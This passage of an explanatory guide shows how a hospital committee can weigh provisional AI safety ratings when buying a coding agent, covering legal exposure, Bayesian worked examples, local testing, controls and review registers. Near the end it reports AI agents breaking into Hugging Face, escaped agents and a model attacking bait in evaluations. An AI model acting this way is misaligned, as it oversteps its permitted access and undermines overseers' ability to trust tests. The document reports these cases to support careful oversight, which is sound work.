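False statements about a model's safety can have legal consequences even if the contract doesn't mention them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Brinsa, a consultant, describes how the ban could apply to AI developers in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026). A statement or omission is deceptive if it matters to customers and is likely to mislead a reasonable one. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Brinsa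 writes that words such as "sandboxed" and "monitored" in a sales presentation could count as testable claims.

On that reading, "78% on this benchmark" is plainly an objective claim. "Upper tier not reached" is harder to challenge because it reports a judgment, which a developer can get wrong in good faith. The challenge would be easier if the developer had barely tested the model, since customers would assume that reasonable testing supported the statement. The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair but not deceptive, but it must then show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. General worry about a model's abilities wouldn't meet that standard.

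On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the voluntary White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on 14 October. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

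The FTC had announced no formal action against either company by early November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Its inquiry also includes METR, which both companies had used to examine incidents. The inquiry is a reason to keep copies of the vendor's claims, but it isn't evidence that any rating is false. It reportedly concerns harm to consumers, and nothing public indicates that the FTC is checking capability tiers.

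SB 53 addresses such statements more directly by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, but only California's attorney general can sue under the law.

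The excuse for honest mistakes can hurt buyers, because a careless developer may be able to use it too. Without it, though, lawyers would advise developers to publish as little as possible, or to replace "did not reach the threshold" with wording too vague to be false. The hospital would then have less to put in Annex 2. It is better off with a specific claim, even one that turns out to be an honest mistake, because a specialist can test the claim and the contract can give the hospital a right to leave if it is false.

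## Deciding while the rating is still provisional

The hospital has to choose before it gets answers to some of the questions it has asked. Banks sometimes face the same problem. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, revised in April 2026, says validation generally comes before a model's first use, but accepts that an urgent business need may not leave time for it. The bank should then give more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned, and restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover Agent A even at a bank, but a hospital can take the same approach.

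The committee can work through six steps:

1. Classify the use by the harm that a wrong rating could do.
2. Ask whether the decision depends on the rating at all.
3. Discount the rating for what the developer hasn't shown.
4. Test the product locally.
5. Add controls that limit the harm if the rating is wrong.
6. Approve, approve with limits, wait or refuse, and record the decision.

### Classifying the use

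Suppose the hospital wants Agent A to maintain its laboratory scripts and the web page with the canteen menu. If the agent botches a repair to the web page, staff see yesterday's menu, but a bad repair to a laboratory script could lead a doctor to treat a patient based on a wrong potassium value.

US federal agencies make a similar classification under OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that affect rights or safety, even if a person oversees those decisions.

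The laboratory scripts are a borderline case under this wording, because doctors act on laboratory results but the agent only writes the code that carries them. A department in a hurry could argue that the use is low-impact. The committee would do better to ask whether anyone would notice a wrong result before it reached a patient, and if not, it should classify the use as high-harm. Someone outside the department that wants the product should make this decision, because it takes a lot of judgement. FedScoop found that federal agencies differed in how thoroughly they classified their uses, although most said they followed the same definition.

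### Whether the decision depends on the rating

The committee should ask whether it would make the same decision if the rating were one step worse. If so, it doesn't need the rating. For example, it would try Agent A on the canteen page whether the benchmark score was 78% or 60%, because an afternoon's trial would reveal any problem.

The decision about the laboratory scripts is harder. The claim "upper tier not reached" has a blocking gap, so the committee has to proceed as if no tier had been assigned. It can still decide by assuming the model has reached the upper tier and giving the agent no internet access, no passwords, and only a folder of copied files. If the committee would accept a highly capable attacker's tool under those conditions, it doesn't need the missing finding. Otherwise it has to wait for better evidence or refuse.

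### One purchase in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. An agent is *suitable* if it almost never corrupts a laboratory result without anyone noticing. Before looking at any evidence, the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that Agent A is suitable. This is like drawing one agent at random from 200, of which 100 are suitable.

Suppose a developer has disclosed its test method and an outsider has checked it. The test passes 90% of suitable agents and 10% of unsuitable ones, so 90 suitable and 10 unsuitable agents pass. The chance that an agent is suitable, given that it passed, is

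90 ÷ (90 + 10) = 90%

With an undisclosed method, the developer may have chosen a generous harness or counted the best of several attempts. Suppose 95% of suitable agents pass, but so do 60% of unsuitable ones. The chance is then only

95 ÷ (95 + 60) = 61%

The discount for the undisclosed method is the difference between 90% and 61%.

Now suppose that the hospital gains 3 if it approves a suitable agent and loses 10 if it approves an unsuitable one. The unit could be $10,000. If *p* is the probability that the agent is suitable, approval pays on average when

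3*p* > 10 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 10 ÷ 13 ≈ 77%

Only the disclosed rating meets this threshold. At the undisclosed rating's 61%, the hospital would lose an average of 2.0 by approving the agent.

A local test can make up the difference. Suppose 95% of suitable agents pass it and 19% of unsuitable ones do, so a suitable agent is five times as likely to pass. Of the 95 suitable agents that passed the developer's test, about 90 pass again. Of the 60 unsuitable ones, about 11 do. The probability rises to

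90 ÷ (90 + 11) ≈ 89%

Approval would now bring an average gain of 1.5.

The committee shouldn't discount a bad score in the same way, because failing a lenient test is almost as strong a sign that an agent is unsuitable as failing a strict one. Under the undisclosed method, 5 suitable and 40 unsuitable agents fail, so an agent that fails has only an 11% chance of being suitable. Under the disclosed method, that chance is 10%.

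### Which assumptions matter

The committee has to guess most of these inputs, so it should find out which guesses could change the decision. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | After the rating | After the local test | Needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 61% | 89% | 77% |
| Starting estimate of 30% | 40% | 77% | 77% |
| Starting estimate of 70% | 79% | 95% | 77% |
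| Developer's test passes 30% of unsuitable agents | 76% | 94% | 77% |
| Developer's test passes 95% of unsuitable agents | 50% | 83% | 77% |
| Suitable agents only twice as likely to pass the local test | 61% | 76% | 77% |
| Loss of 30 | 61% | 89% | 91% |
| Loss of 1 | 61% | 89% | 25% |

The committee knows least about the share of unsuitable agents that pass the developer's test. In the worst case for a blocking gap, unsuitable agents may pass as often as suitable ones, and the rating gives no reason to move from the starting 50%. The rating alone could justify approval only if no more than 28% of unsuitable agents pass, and a buyer who can't see the method has no basis for assuming that.

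The size of the loss matters even more. If the loss is 30, neither the local test nor a disclosed rating is enough on its own to justify approving the agent. If it is 1, which is closer to the loss for the canteen page, the committee could approve the agent without any rating.

The hospital can check its guess about the local test by running the test on a tool it already knows is bad. If the bad tool passes, the test doesn't separate good agents from bad ones, and a pass by Agent A is little evidence that it is good.

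### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the vendor sends a system card, a brochure and a link to a leaderboard, all showing 78%. If the leaderboard copied its figure from the developer, all three rest on a single test. A committee that counted them as three separate passes would multiply the odds of suitability by 95 ÷ 60 three times, arrive at a probability of 80% and approve the agent, even though the second and third documents added no evidence.

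A local test can also overlap with the developer's. An agent may have passed the developer's test because it had trained on public programming tasks. If the hospital takes its own test from the same tasks, most unsuitable agents that passed the first test will also pass the second. If 76% of them do, instead of 19%, the probability rises only to 66%. The pass rates used for the local test should therefore be those of agents that have already passed the developer's. The fifty old scripts are valuable because the developer has never seen them.

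The Federal Reserve warns banks that models relying on the same assumptions, data or methods can go wrong together. If the hospital's coding agent and pharmacy chatbot both run on the same developer's model, their two risk acceptances depend on one rating whose methodology is undisclosed. Each acceptance should therefore name the underlying model.

### How many local runs are enough

OMB gives agencies two ways to test AI they can't inspect directly. They can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and receive the results. The hospital should run the tests itself, preferably in a trial environment, because the vendor would otherwise see the test scripts.

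A repair that visibly fails wastes time, but a silent error can harm a patient, so the committee should count silent errors separately. If an agent makes one in a share *p* of its repairs, its chance of getting through *n* independent runs without any is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the hospital needs enough runs that an agent with a 1% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

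0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 runs, or about 300. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples above 30. After *n* cases without an event, the upper limit on the event rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Fifty clean runs therefore support only a rate below 6%, while 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that researchers may want a different level of confidence. For 99% confidence, the hospital would need about 460 clean runs.

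The limit is an upper bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, cautions that the rule can make an event nobody has observed look more frequent than it is. An agent with 300 clean runs might make an error in 0.9% of its repairs or in almost none.

In the worked example, suitable agents were five times as likely as unsuitable ones to pass the local test. That ratio is about right for a test of fifty scripts with no silent errors allowed, if suitable agents make silent errors in 0.1% of repairs and unsuitable ones in 3.3%. If unsuitable agents make them in only 1% of repairs, they pass the fifty-script test 61% of the time, and a pass raises the probability that an agent is suitable from 61% to just 71%. They pass a 300-script test only 5% of the time, so passing that test raises the probability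 to 96%, but about a quarter of suitable agents fail it too. If the hospital wants to allow one error and still support an error rate below 1%, it should plan about 470 runs from the start, because adding runs after a failure until the result looks acceptable would make the test unreliable.

The formula requires independent runs, and running fifty scripts six times each doesn't provide 300 of them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports on a low-cost model that carried out airline tasks. The model succeeded in 29.6% of single runs, and in all five trials on 8.0% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded all five times on only 0.2% of them. Some tasks must have been much easier than others, and repeating those would reveal little about the rest. The hospital therefore needs 300 different scripts, which it could get by pooling scripts with other hospitals. It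 should also run some of them more than once, because a single success in the airline tests was poor evidence that the model would manage the same task again.

Someone also has to check every result, because the airline model produced no error message when it broke the rules. If the hospital's checkers notice only half of the silent errors, 300 apparently clean runs support an error rate below 2%, not below 1%. Even at a true rate of 1%, 2,000 repairs a year would leave 20 corrupted scripts.

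### What a local test can't show

Failures can be too rare to detect with any test a hospital could afford. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes models that typically showed no failure in 2,000 runs each. That supports a rate below 0.15%, but the researchers couldn't tell whether *fine-tuning*, a further round of training, had made failures rarer. Their method reverses the effect of fine-tuning on the scores the model gives to possible next words, which makes failures common enough to measure, and then estimates the original rate. Customers of a closed product usually can't access those scores.

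Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If it does so once in a million requests, 300 test runs have a 0.03% chance of catching it, while a billion requests would produce about 1,000 cases. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce the dangerous behaviour, then forecast the worst cases in a set of queries up to 1,000 times larger. Even if the hospital could use this method, 300 runs would let it forecast only up to 300,000 requests.

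The formula also fails for deliberate attacks, because it assumes that the test runs resemble the work to come. An attacker searches for an instruction that makes the agent misbehave and then uses it every time. A weakness that affects one request in 100,000 would probably never appear in the hospital's test, yet it could work on every attempt. Old runs also become much less useful for predicting future ones after someone publishes a new attack method or the vendor updates the model.

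If the possible harm is catastrophic, even a good local test adds too little evidence to justify approval. With a loss of 10,000 instead of 10, the hospital would need to be 99.97% sure that the agent is suitable. To get there from 61%, it would need a test that suitable agents were about 2,100 times as likely to pass as unsuitable ones. It would also have to stage serious attacks with an unfiltered model, which it has neither the permission nor the skill to do.

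A local test therefore can't replace a finding on catastrophic misuse. If the decision depends on one, the committee needs disclosed evidence from the developer or a report from a qualified outsider. Refusing to buy the model wouldn't make it less dangerous to the rest of the world, but the hospital does control what the agent could do with the access it is given.

### Controls that make up for missing evidence

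A *compensating control* limits harm when the evidence for a rating is missing, so it has to work even if the rating is wrong. Asking a model to review its own repairs is a poor control, because whatever caused an error in a repair may also cause the model to miss it.

*Reason Less, Verify More* proposes a fixed check, an ordinary program that blocks a known forbidden step every time the agent attempts it. The hospital's version could run each repaired script on 1,000 old laboratory records and reject the repair if a column disappears, a unit changes or a value differs. The check stops only the errors that someone thought to test for.

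Human approval can catch other errors, but TAIRC argues that buyers should count it as a safeguard only if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to intervene. A programmer who has to approve forty changes in a morning doesn't have the time. Restricting the agent to copied files is more dependable because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention.

Suppose these controls reduce the loss from 10 to 3, and the programmer's time reduces the gain from 3 to 2.5. Approval then needs a probability of only 3 ÷ 5.5, or 55%.

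| Probability that the agent is suitable | Average result without controls | Average result with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, no evidence | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| 61%, undisclosed rating | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| 89%, with fifty clean scripts | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| 96%, with 300 clean scripts | +2.5 | +2.3 |

The undisclosed rating is now just enough for approval with limits. The controls remain worth their cost until the probability reaches about 93%.

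### Making and recording the decision

In this example, between 55% and 93% the committee would approve the agent with limits, and above 93% it would approve it without them. Below 55%, waiting makes sense if specific evidence that could change the decision is due on a set date, such as an evaluation file that the vendor owes within 14 days. If no such evidence is coming and no further control would reduce the loss enough, the committee should refuse.

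A pilot is a form of limited approval. OMB exempts a pilot from its minimum practices only if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks it centrally. Even then, the agency must apply the practices where it can. Without conditions like these, a pilot can become permanent even though no one decided that it should.

One named person has to accept the remaining risk. At CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, the chief information officer decides whether the risk of operating a system is acceptable. OMB also requires a review of the impact assessment by someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system, and the person who accepts the risk must see that reviewer's comments. The hospital's record could fit on one page:

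| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Owner | Chief operating officer, by name and signature |
| Use | Repair of laboratory scripts on copied data; classified as high-harm |
| Product | Agent A, with the model version, harness, filters and tools listed in the contract |
| Ratings | "78%" on the named benchmark; "upper tier not reached" for cyberattack ability |
| Missing evidence | Harness and token budget for the benchmark; elicitation and treatment of refusals for the tier |
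| Discount | The score gives a 61% chance of suitability; the hospital plans as if the model had reached the upper tier |
| Local evidence | Fifty unseen scripts, no silent errors; supports an error rate below 6% |
| Assumptions | The scripts resemble future work; checkers notice silent errors; the tested product is the one in use |
| Controls | No internet access or passwords; fixed check on 1,000 records; a programmer approves each change, up to ten a day |
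| Remaining risk | A silent error could pass both checks and reach a patient's record |
| Reviewer's objection | Fifty scripts are too few to remove any control |
| Decision | Approved with limits on 14 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 14 March 2027, or earlier if the product changes |

A good test of such a record, suggested by TAIRC, is whether a qualified reviewer could reconstruct the decision from it without relying on the vendor's sales presentation. The assumptions matter most for this, because from them the reviewer can see what would have to be false for the decision to be wrong.

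Some organisations replace the expiry date with regular reviews. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* quotes NIST guidance that lets an official review a system at a set frequency instead of giving its authorisation a termination date. This may suit a system that staff monitor continuously. An end date is safer for a provisional rating, because the agent stops if everyone forgets to renew its authorisation, instead of running on after a missed review.

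### Delay, paperwork and formality

One objection is that the procedure could keep useful tools from people who need them, and for the canteen page this is right. With a loss of 1 and a gain of 3, approval needs a probability of only 25%, and the committee started at 50%. The committee should stop after the second step and let the kitchen staff try the agent.

For the laboratory scripts, testing the agent first is usually worth the delay. With the controls in place, running the fifty-script test first raises the average result from 0.4 to 1.2, because the hospital can refuse an agent that fails. If the test takes three weeks and the gain of 2.5 would accrue evenly over a year, the delay forfeits at most 0.14. The case against waiting is stronger if the old scripts are already holding up patients' results. The hospital could then approve the agent with limits at once and run the test alongside.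 Brundage and colleagues argue that a lack of outside scrutiny makes it harder to use AI confidently where the stakes are high, so more disclosure from developers would shorten the wait.

A second worry is that large vendors will win because they have more paperwork. This can happen even with small purchases, for which OCP advises public buyers to concentrate on standardised compliance and security documents, service agreements and clear costs. A two-person firm with a better product may not have these ready, as an established company does. Trying both products on the canteen page for an afternoon would be fairer.

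The committee can test both vendors' agents on the same unseen laboratory scripts, and extensive documentation earns no credit if unsuitable products also come with it. But large developers keep an advantage in showing evidence about dangerous capabilities, because few small ones can pay for an outside audit. A small vendor that builds on a large developer's model can pass on that developer's evidence, but a small developer that trains its own model may have nothing comparable. The committee can only offset this by restricting the agent's access more tightly, and some good products will lose sales as a result.

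The procedure could also become a formality, and the US government's experience suggests that this risk is serious. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply OMB's minimum practices to high-impact uses or stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* draws on agencies' published inventories of AI uses and on questions sent to 28 agencies, some of which didn't reply. The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot products as not high-impact, which exempted them from the minimum practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review wasn't complete. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no updated inventory.

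Some of the reclassifications may have been correct, since an office assistant often has little effect on anyone's rights or safety. The rules also led the Department of Veterans Affairs to retire four high-impact uses or move them back to an earlier stage, and the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't comply. Still, the easiest way for an agency to escape the requirements was to change a label, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the change was justified.

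For the canteen page, one line in the hospital's list of AI products is enough, because a full risk-acceptance record would be a formality from the first day. For the laboratory scripts, the hospital should require anyone who lowers the classification to give a written reason and get a signature from someone outside the department. The expiry date should also have a consequence that doesn't depend on anyone reading the form. For example, the IT department could set the agent's access to the script folder to end automatically on 14 March.

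## Reviewing a rating and knowing when it has lapsed

The hospital's approval of Agent A ends on 14 March 2027, but it may have to end sooner because it depends on assumptions about the benchmark, the model, and the developer's policy and conduct, any of which can fail before then. An event that casts doubt on one of these assumptions should *reopen* the approval. Someone then removes the doubtful item from the record and checks whether the decision is still justified without it. If it isn't, the approval has *lapsed*, and the agent stops until the committee decides again.

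### The test proves faulty

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. In each task, a model has to fix a reported bug without seeing the tests that will check its work. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and developers regularly quoted scores on it when they launched models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting those scores.

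OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, so correct repairs failed.

OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the flawed tasks still number 82, or 16.4% of the 500. Two agents that score 78% and 71% differ by only 35 tasks, so the flawed ones could account for the whole gap. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI competes on such scores and might want a benchmark retired, but it included its own model in the evidence and published examples that any programmer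 can check.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by software agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a review by human engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that 80.3% came from broken ones. A model can pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement or, if the tests check too little, by submitting an incomplete repair.

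A buyer who swapped one score for the other in February had to start again five months later. It is better to drop the score and check what the remaining evidence supports. Suppose that in January 2027 someone finds similar faults in the benchmark behind Agent A's 78%. The committee goes back to its starting estimate of 50%, and the fifty clean scripts raise that to 83%. Approval with limits needs only 55%, so the approval stands, but the score no longer gives the hospital any reason to prefer A to B.

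Tests for dangerous abilities can be faulty too. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic (2026) still lists this admission on its policy page, along with its view that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. A buyer relying on a "not reached" result from those evaluations should have asked Anthropic which ones were affected, and treated the tier as missing until it answered.

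Some corrections are too small to change a decision. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed on most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through their results takes longer to fall to 50%, so their horizons came out too long. METR (2026) reports that the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

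A horizon of 10 hours might therefore have become 8. METR's margins of error often extend to a factor of two in either direction, so a buyer who had recorded "5 to 20 hours" could change the figure and finish the review in minutes, while one who had used "10 hours" as a limit had to reconsider.

The estimate is also fragile in ways that no correction will fix. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model solved every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered data showed strictly better performance. Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon to about 7 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

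METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a dated list of updates that includes the March correction and a May warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. A buyer can check such a list in a minute, which is a good reason to prefer sources that keep one.

### The model or its tier changes

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical tier. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before. Experts then watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. Twenty-five days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model in the Critical tier.

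A buyer whose product ran on an older OpenAI model didn't need to switch it off, since the older model's tier hadn't changed. But in August the buyer should have asked its vendor whether the product would move to Astra, and refused any automatic upgrade. Otherwise an approval written for a High model could have covered a Critical one. After 1 September, the buyer should have treated Astra as a new purchase with its own record.

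That record should include the configuration as well as the tier. OpenAI's published cybersecurity results came from a version with special access for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, rather than the default one. OpenAI also expected the safeguards at launch to cause more friction than it eventually wanted, and planned to keep adjusting them. A buyer could therefore tell on the first day that the safeguards would change, but not when. The monitor for unauthorised behaviour can also interrupt everyday work. When it intervenes in a task sent through the API, the task stops, so a hospital would need to know what happens to a half-repaired script.

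OpenAI announced Astra's change of tier publicly, but a developer or vendor can also make a change without telling the customer. Such a *silent update* can cause configuration drift under an unchanged product name. Some model names refer to a fixed snapshot and others to the newest version, so the hospital should ask for a fixed snapshot and log the model name returned with each response. It should also rely on the notice clause in its contract, although a vendor can't pass on a change it hasn't heard about.

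The hospital needs a test to detect changes made without a new name. It could rerun twenty of its old scripts every week and raise an alarm if three or more fail. Suppose Agent A normally repairs 95% of them, and that the scripts are equally hard. If an update cuts this to 80%, the check has a 79% chance of catching the drop in the first week. It gives a false alarm in about one week in thirteen, or roughly once during a ninety-day approval, so the hospital should first respond to an alarm by running the scripts again.

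This check would miss a new filter, or a model that is just as good at scripts but better at breaking into networks. To detect filters, the hospital can add a few harmless requests that a filter might block, such as asking the agent to look for security holes in a script, and note whether it refuses. The hospital has no simple test for an increase in dangerous ability, so it should assume that any new version is more capable of harm until the developer publishes that version's tier.

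### The developer rewrites its framework

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, under the first version Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

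Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made such a pause depend on competitors. It commits Anthropic to delaying in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, and still believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and it needs time to match them.

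Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. thezvi thinks the change abandons many earlier commitments. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for it inside Anthropic, considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Anthropic may be right about the world as a whole, but a buyer needs to know what this supplier will do if its next model is too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic previously said it would stop, but its response now depends on facts about other companies that a buyer can't observe.

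The buyer lost a reason to expect a pause. It didn't lose a legal right, because the policy was voluntary and Anthropic could always rewrite it. It also kept the existing safeguards. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which should note any changes to the safeguards described in the last one. A buyer who had entered "the developer will stop if its safeguards aren't ready" under remaining risk should have deleted the line in February and asked whether the person who signed would accept the risk without it. A hospital using a coding agent on copied files would probably accept it.

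A label can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and called the revision minor. A form that recorded only "ASL-3" would have looked correct both before and after the revision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records four such revisions in the 134 days after version 3.0, the last on 8 July, or about one every five weeks. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a buyer may get no advance notice. The change log makes each revision quick to check. Version 3.2 gave an oversight trust more say over external reviews, a change few buyers' records would mention. Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for novel weapons, which affected anyone with "not CB-2" on file.

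### An incident contradicts the documents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that evaluations it had believed were isolated had internet access. After that, a buyer could no longer assume that tests were isolated because a developer said so. Internet access can also distort results, because a model may look up an answer it was supposed to work out.

The disclosure came before Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". A buyer who waited for the new rating kept using the old one after the reason to doubt it was public. The buyer should have marked the old rating as doubtful on the day of the disclosure and asked the vendor which evaluations were affected.

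It should also have checked its own controls. The hospital approved Agent A on the assumption that it has no internet access, and the same kind of assumption turned out to be wrong at Anthropic. The IT department can test this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the agent's environment, on the first day and after every change to the network.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents raised a related question about products already in use. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, and added bait that a model could attack instead of doing its work. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting. Astra never did, but a model may behave well only because it recognises the bait. Based on tests it ran after the break-in, OpenAI believes the production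 safeguards of the time would have prevented it.

This makes the safeguards more important for a buyer whose product runs on Sol than whoever wrote the record may have assumed. If the vendor can't confirm that the safeguards are on, the buyer should suspend the product. The buyer would have had to read an announcement about Astra to learn this, so whoever watches for incidents should also follow news of the developer's other models.

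First accounts of an incident can be incomplete. In November, the European Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents. The hospital should keep an incident open until the developer and any investigators have finished, and compare each revised account with its own record.

### A review register

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the kind of review to the speed of change, with periodic deep assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance, automated monitoring of fast-changing ones, and reviews after major events. A hospital can do this with one table and a calendar. The deadlines here are illustrative and run from the day the hospital learns of the event.

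| Trigger | How the hospital finds out | Owner | Deadline | Agent A in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in a test, or a corrected score | Monthly check of the benchmark's page and update log | Head of IT | 10 working days | Runs within its current limits |
| Change to the model, filters, tools or routing | Vendor's notice, logged model name, weekly scripts | Head of IT | Before an announced change; 2 working days for a silent one | Stays on the old version, or loses access to the script folder |
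| New tier or safety level | Vendor's notice, developer's announcements | Security officer | 5 working days | Runs as if in the higher tier |
| New version of the developer's framework | Monthly check of its policy page | Compliance officer | 10 working days | Runs within its current limits |
| Incident that contradicts a document | Vendor, press, regulators | Security officer | Same day to restrict; 5 working days to decide | Reads files but can't change them; off if the incident involved the same product |
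| Expiry date | Calendar | Chief operating officer | Review starts 14 February, ends 14 March | Access ends on 14 March unless renewed |

Each owner should be a named person with a deputy. If a deadline passes without a decision, the agent loses access, because otherwise the easiest way to keep it running would be to leave the review unfinished. Every entry ends with a date, a sentence on what the owner found, and one of four results: keep, tighten, suspend or withdraw.

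Most reviews should take a few minutes, so they shouldn't overwhelm a hospital. The owner first checks whether the changed item appears in the record, and closes the entry if it doesn't.

### From provisional to established

A rating becomes *established* for a particular decision when the buyer no longer has to discount it for a hidden method. There are three ways to get there:

- **Disclosure.** The developer closes every blocking gap, publicly or in confidence, and a competent reader agrees that the test supports the claim.
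- **Reproduction.** Someone independent runs the test on the version the buyer uses and gets a result within the margin of error.
- **Audit.** A qualified outsider examines the specific claim, and the configuration in the audit report matches the deployed one.

The cheapest way to check Agent A's 78% is to reproduce it, since a contractor can rerun 100 tasks. To check "upper tier not reached", the hospital needs the evaluation file or an audit, because a rerun would require an unfiltered model.

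A reproduced score can still be meaningless if the test is bad. Anyone could run SWE-bench Verified, and many did. In July, five months after OpenAI's audit found flaws in the test, CAISI measured Claude Opus 4.8 at 87.1% on it. At most 83.6% of the tasks are free of those flaws, so the model must have passed some flawed ones. However the buyer reviews a rating, the review has to include a check for known faults in the test.

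If Agent A's score became established, the committee could use the 90% it would have assigned to a disclosed and checked result. With fifty clean scripts, the probability that the agent is suitable would then be about 98%. That is above the 93% at which the controls stop being worthwhile, so the programmer could stop approving every change. The ban on internet access should stay until the tier is also established, because the benchmark score provides no evidence about cyberattacks.

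An established rating still needs an expiry date. Disclosure, reproduction and audits all concern a test and a model as they stood on a certain day, and the events in the register can happen the day after. The register catches them only if somebody notices. Suppose such an event occurs every four months on average and the hospital misses three in ten. The chance that it has missed at least one after *m* months is

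1 − *e*^(−0.3*m* ÷ 4)

which is 20% after three months, 36% after six and 59% after a year. If it misses only one in ten, the figure for a year falls to 26%. A buyer that monitors well can therefore give an established rating six months or a year, while ninety days is long enough for a provisional one.

At renewal, the owner should copy the developer's wording again from its current documents. If the developer has changed the wording and no one has noticed, putting a new date on the old form would keep the outdated version.
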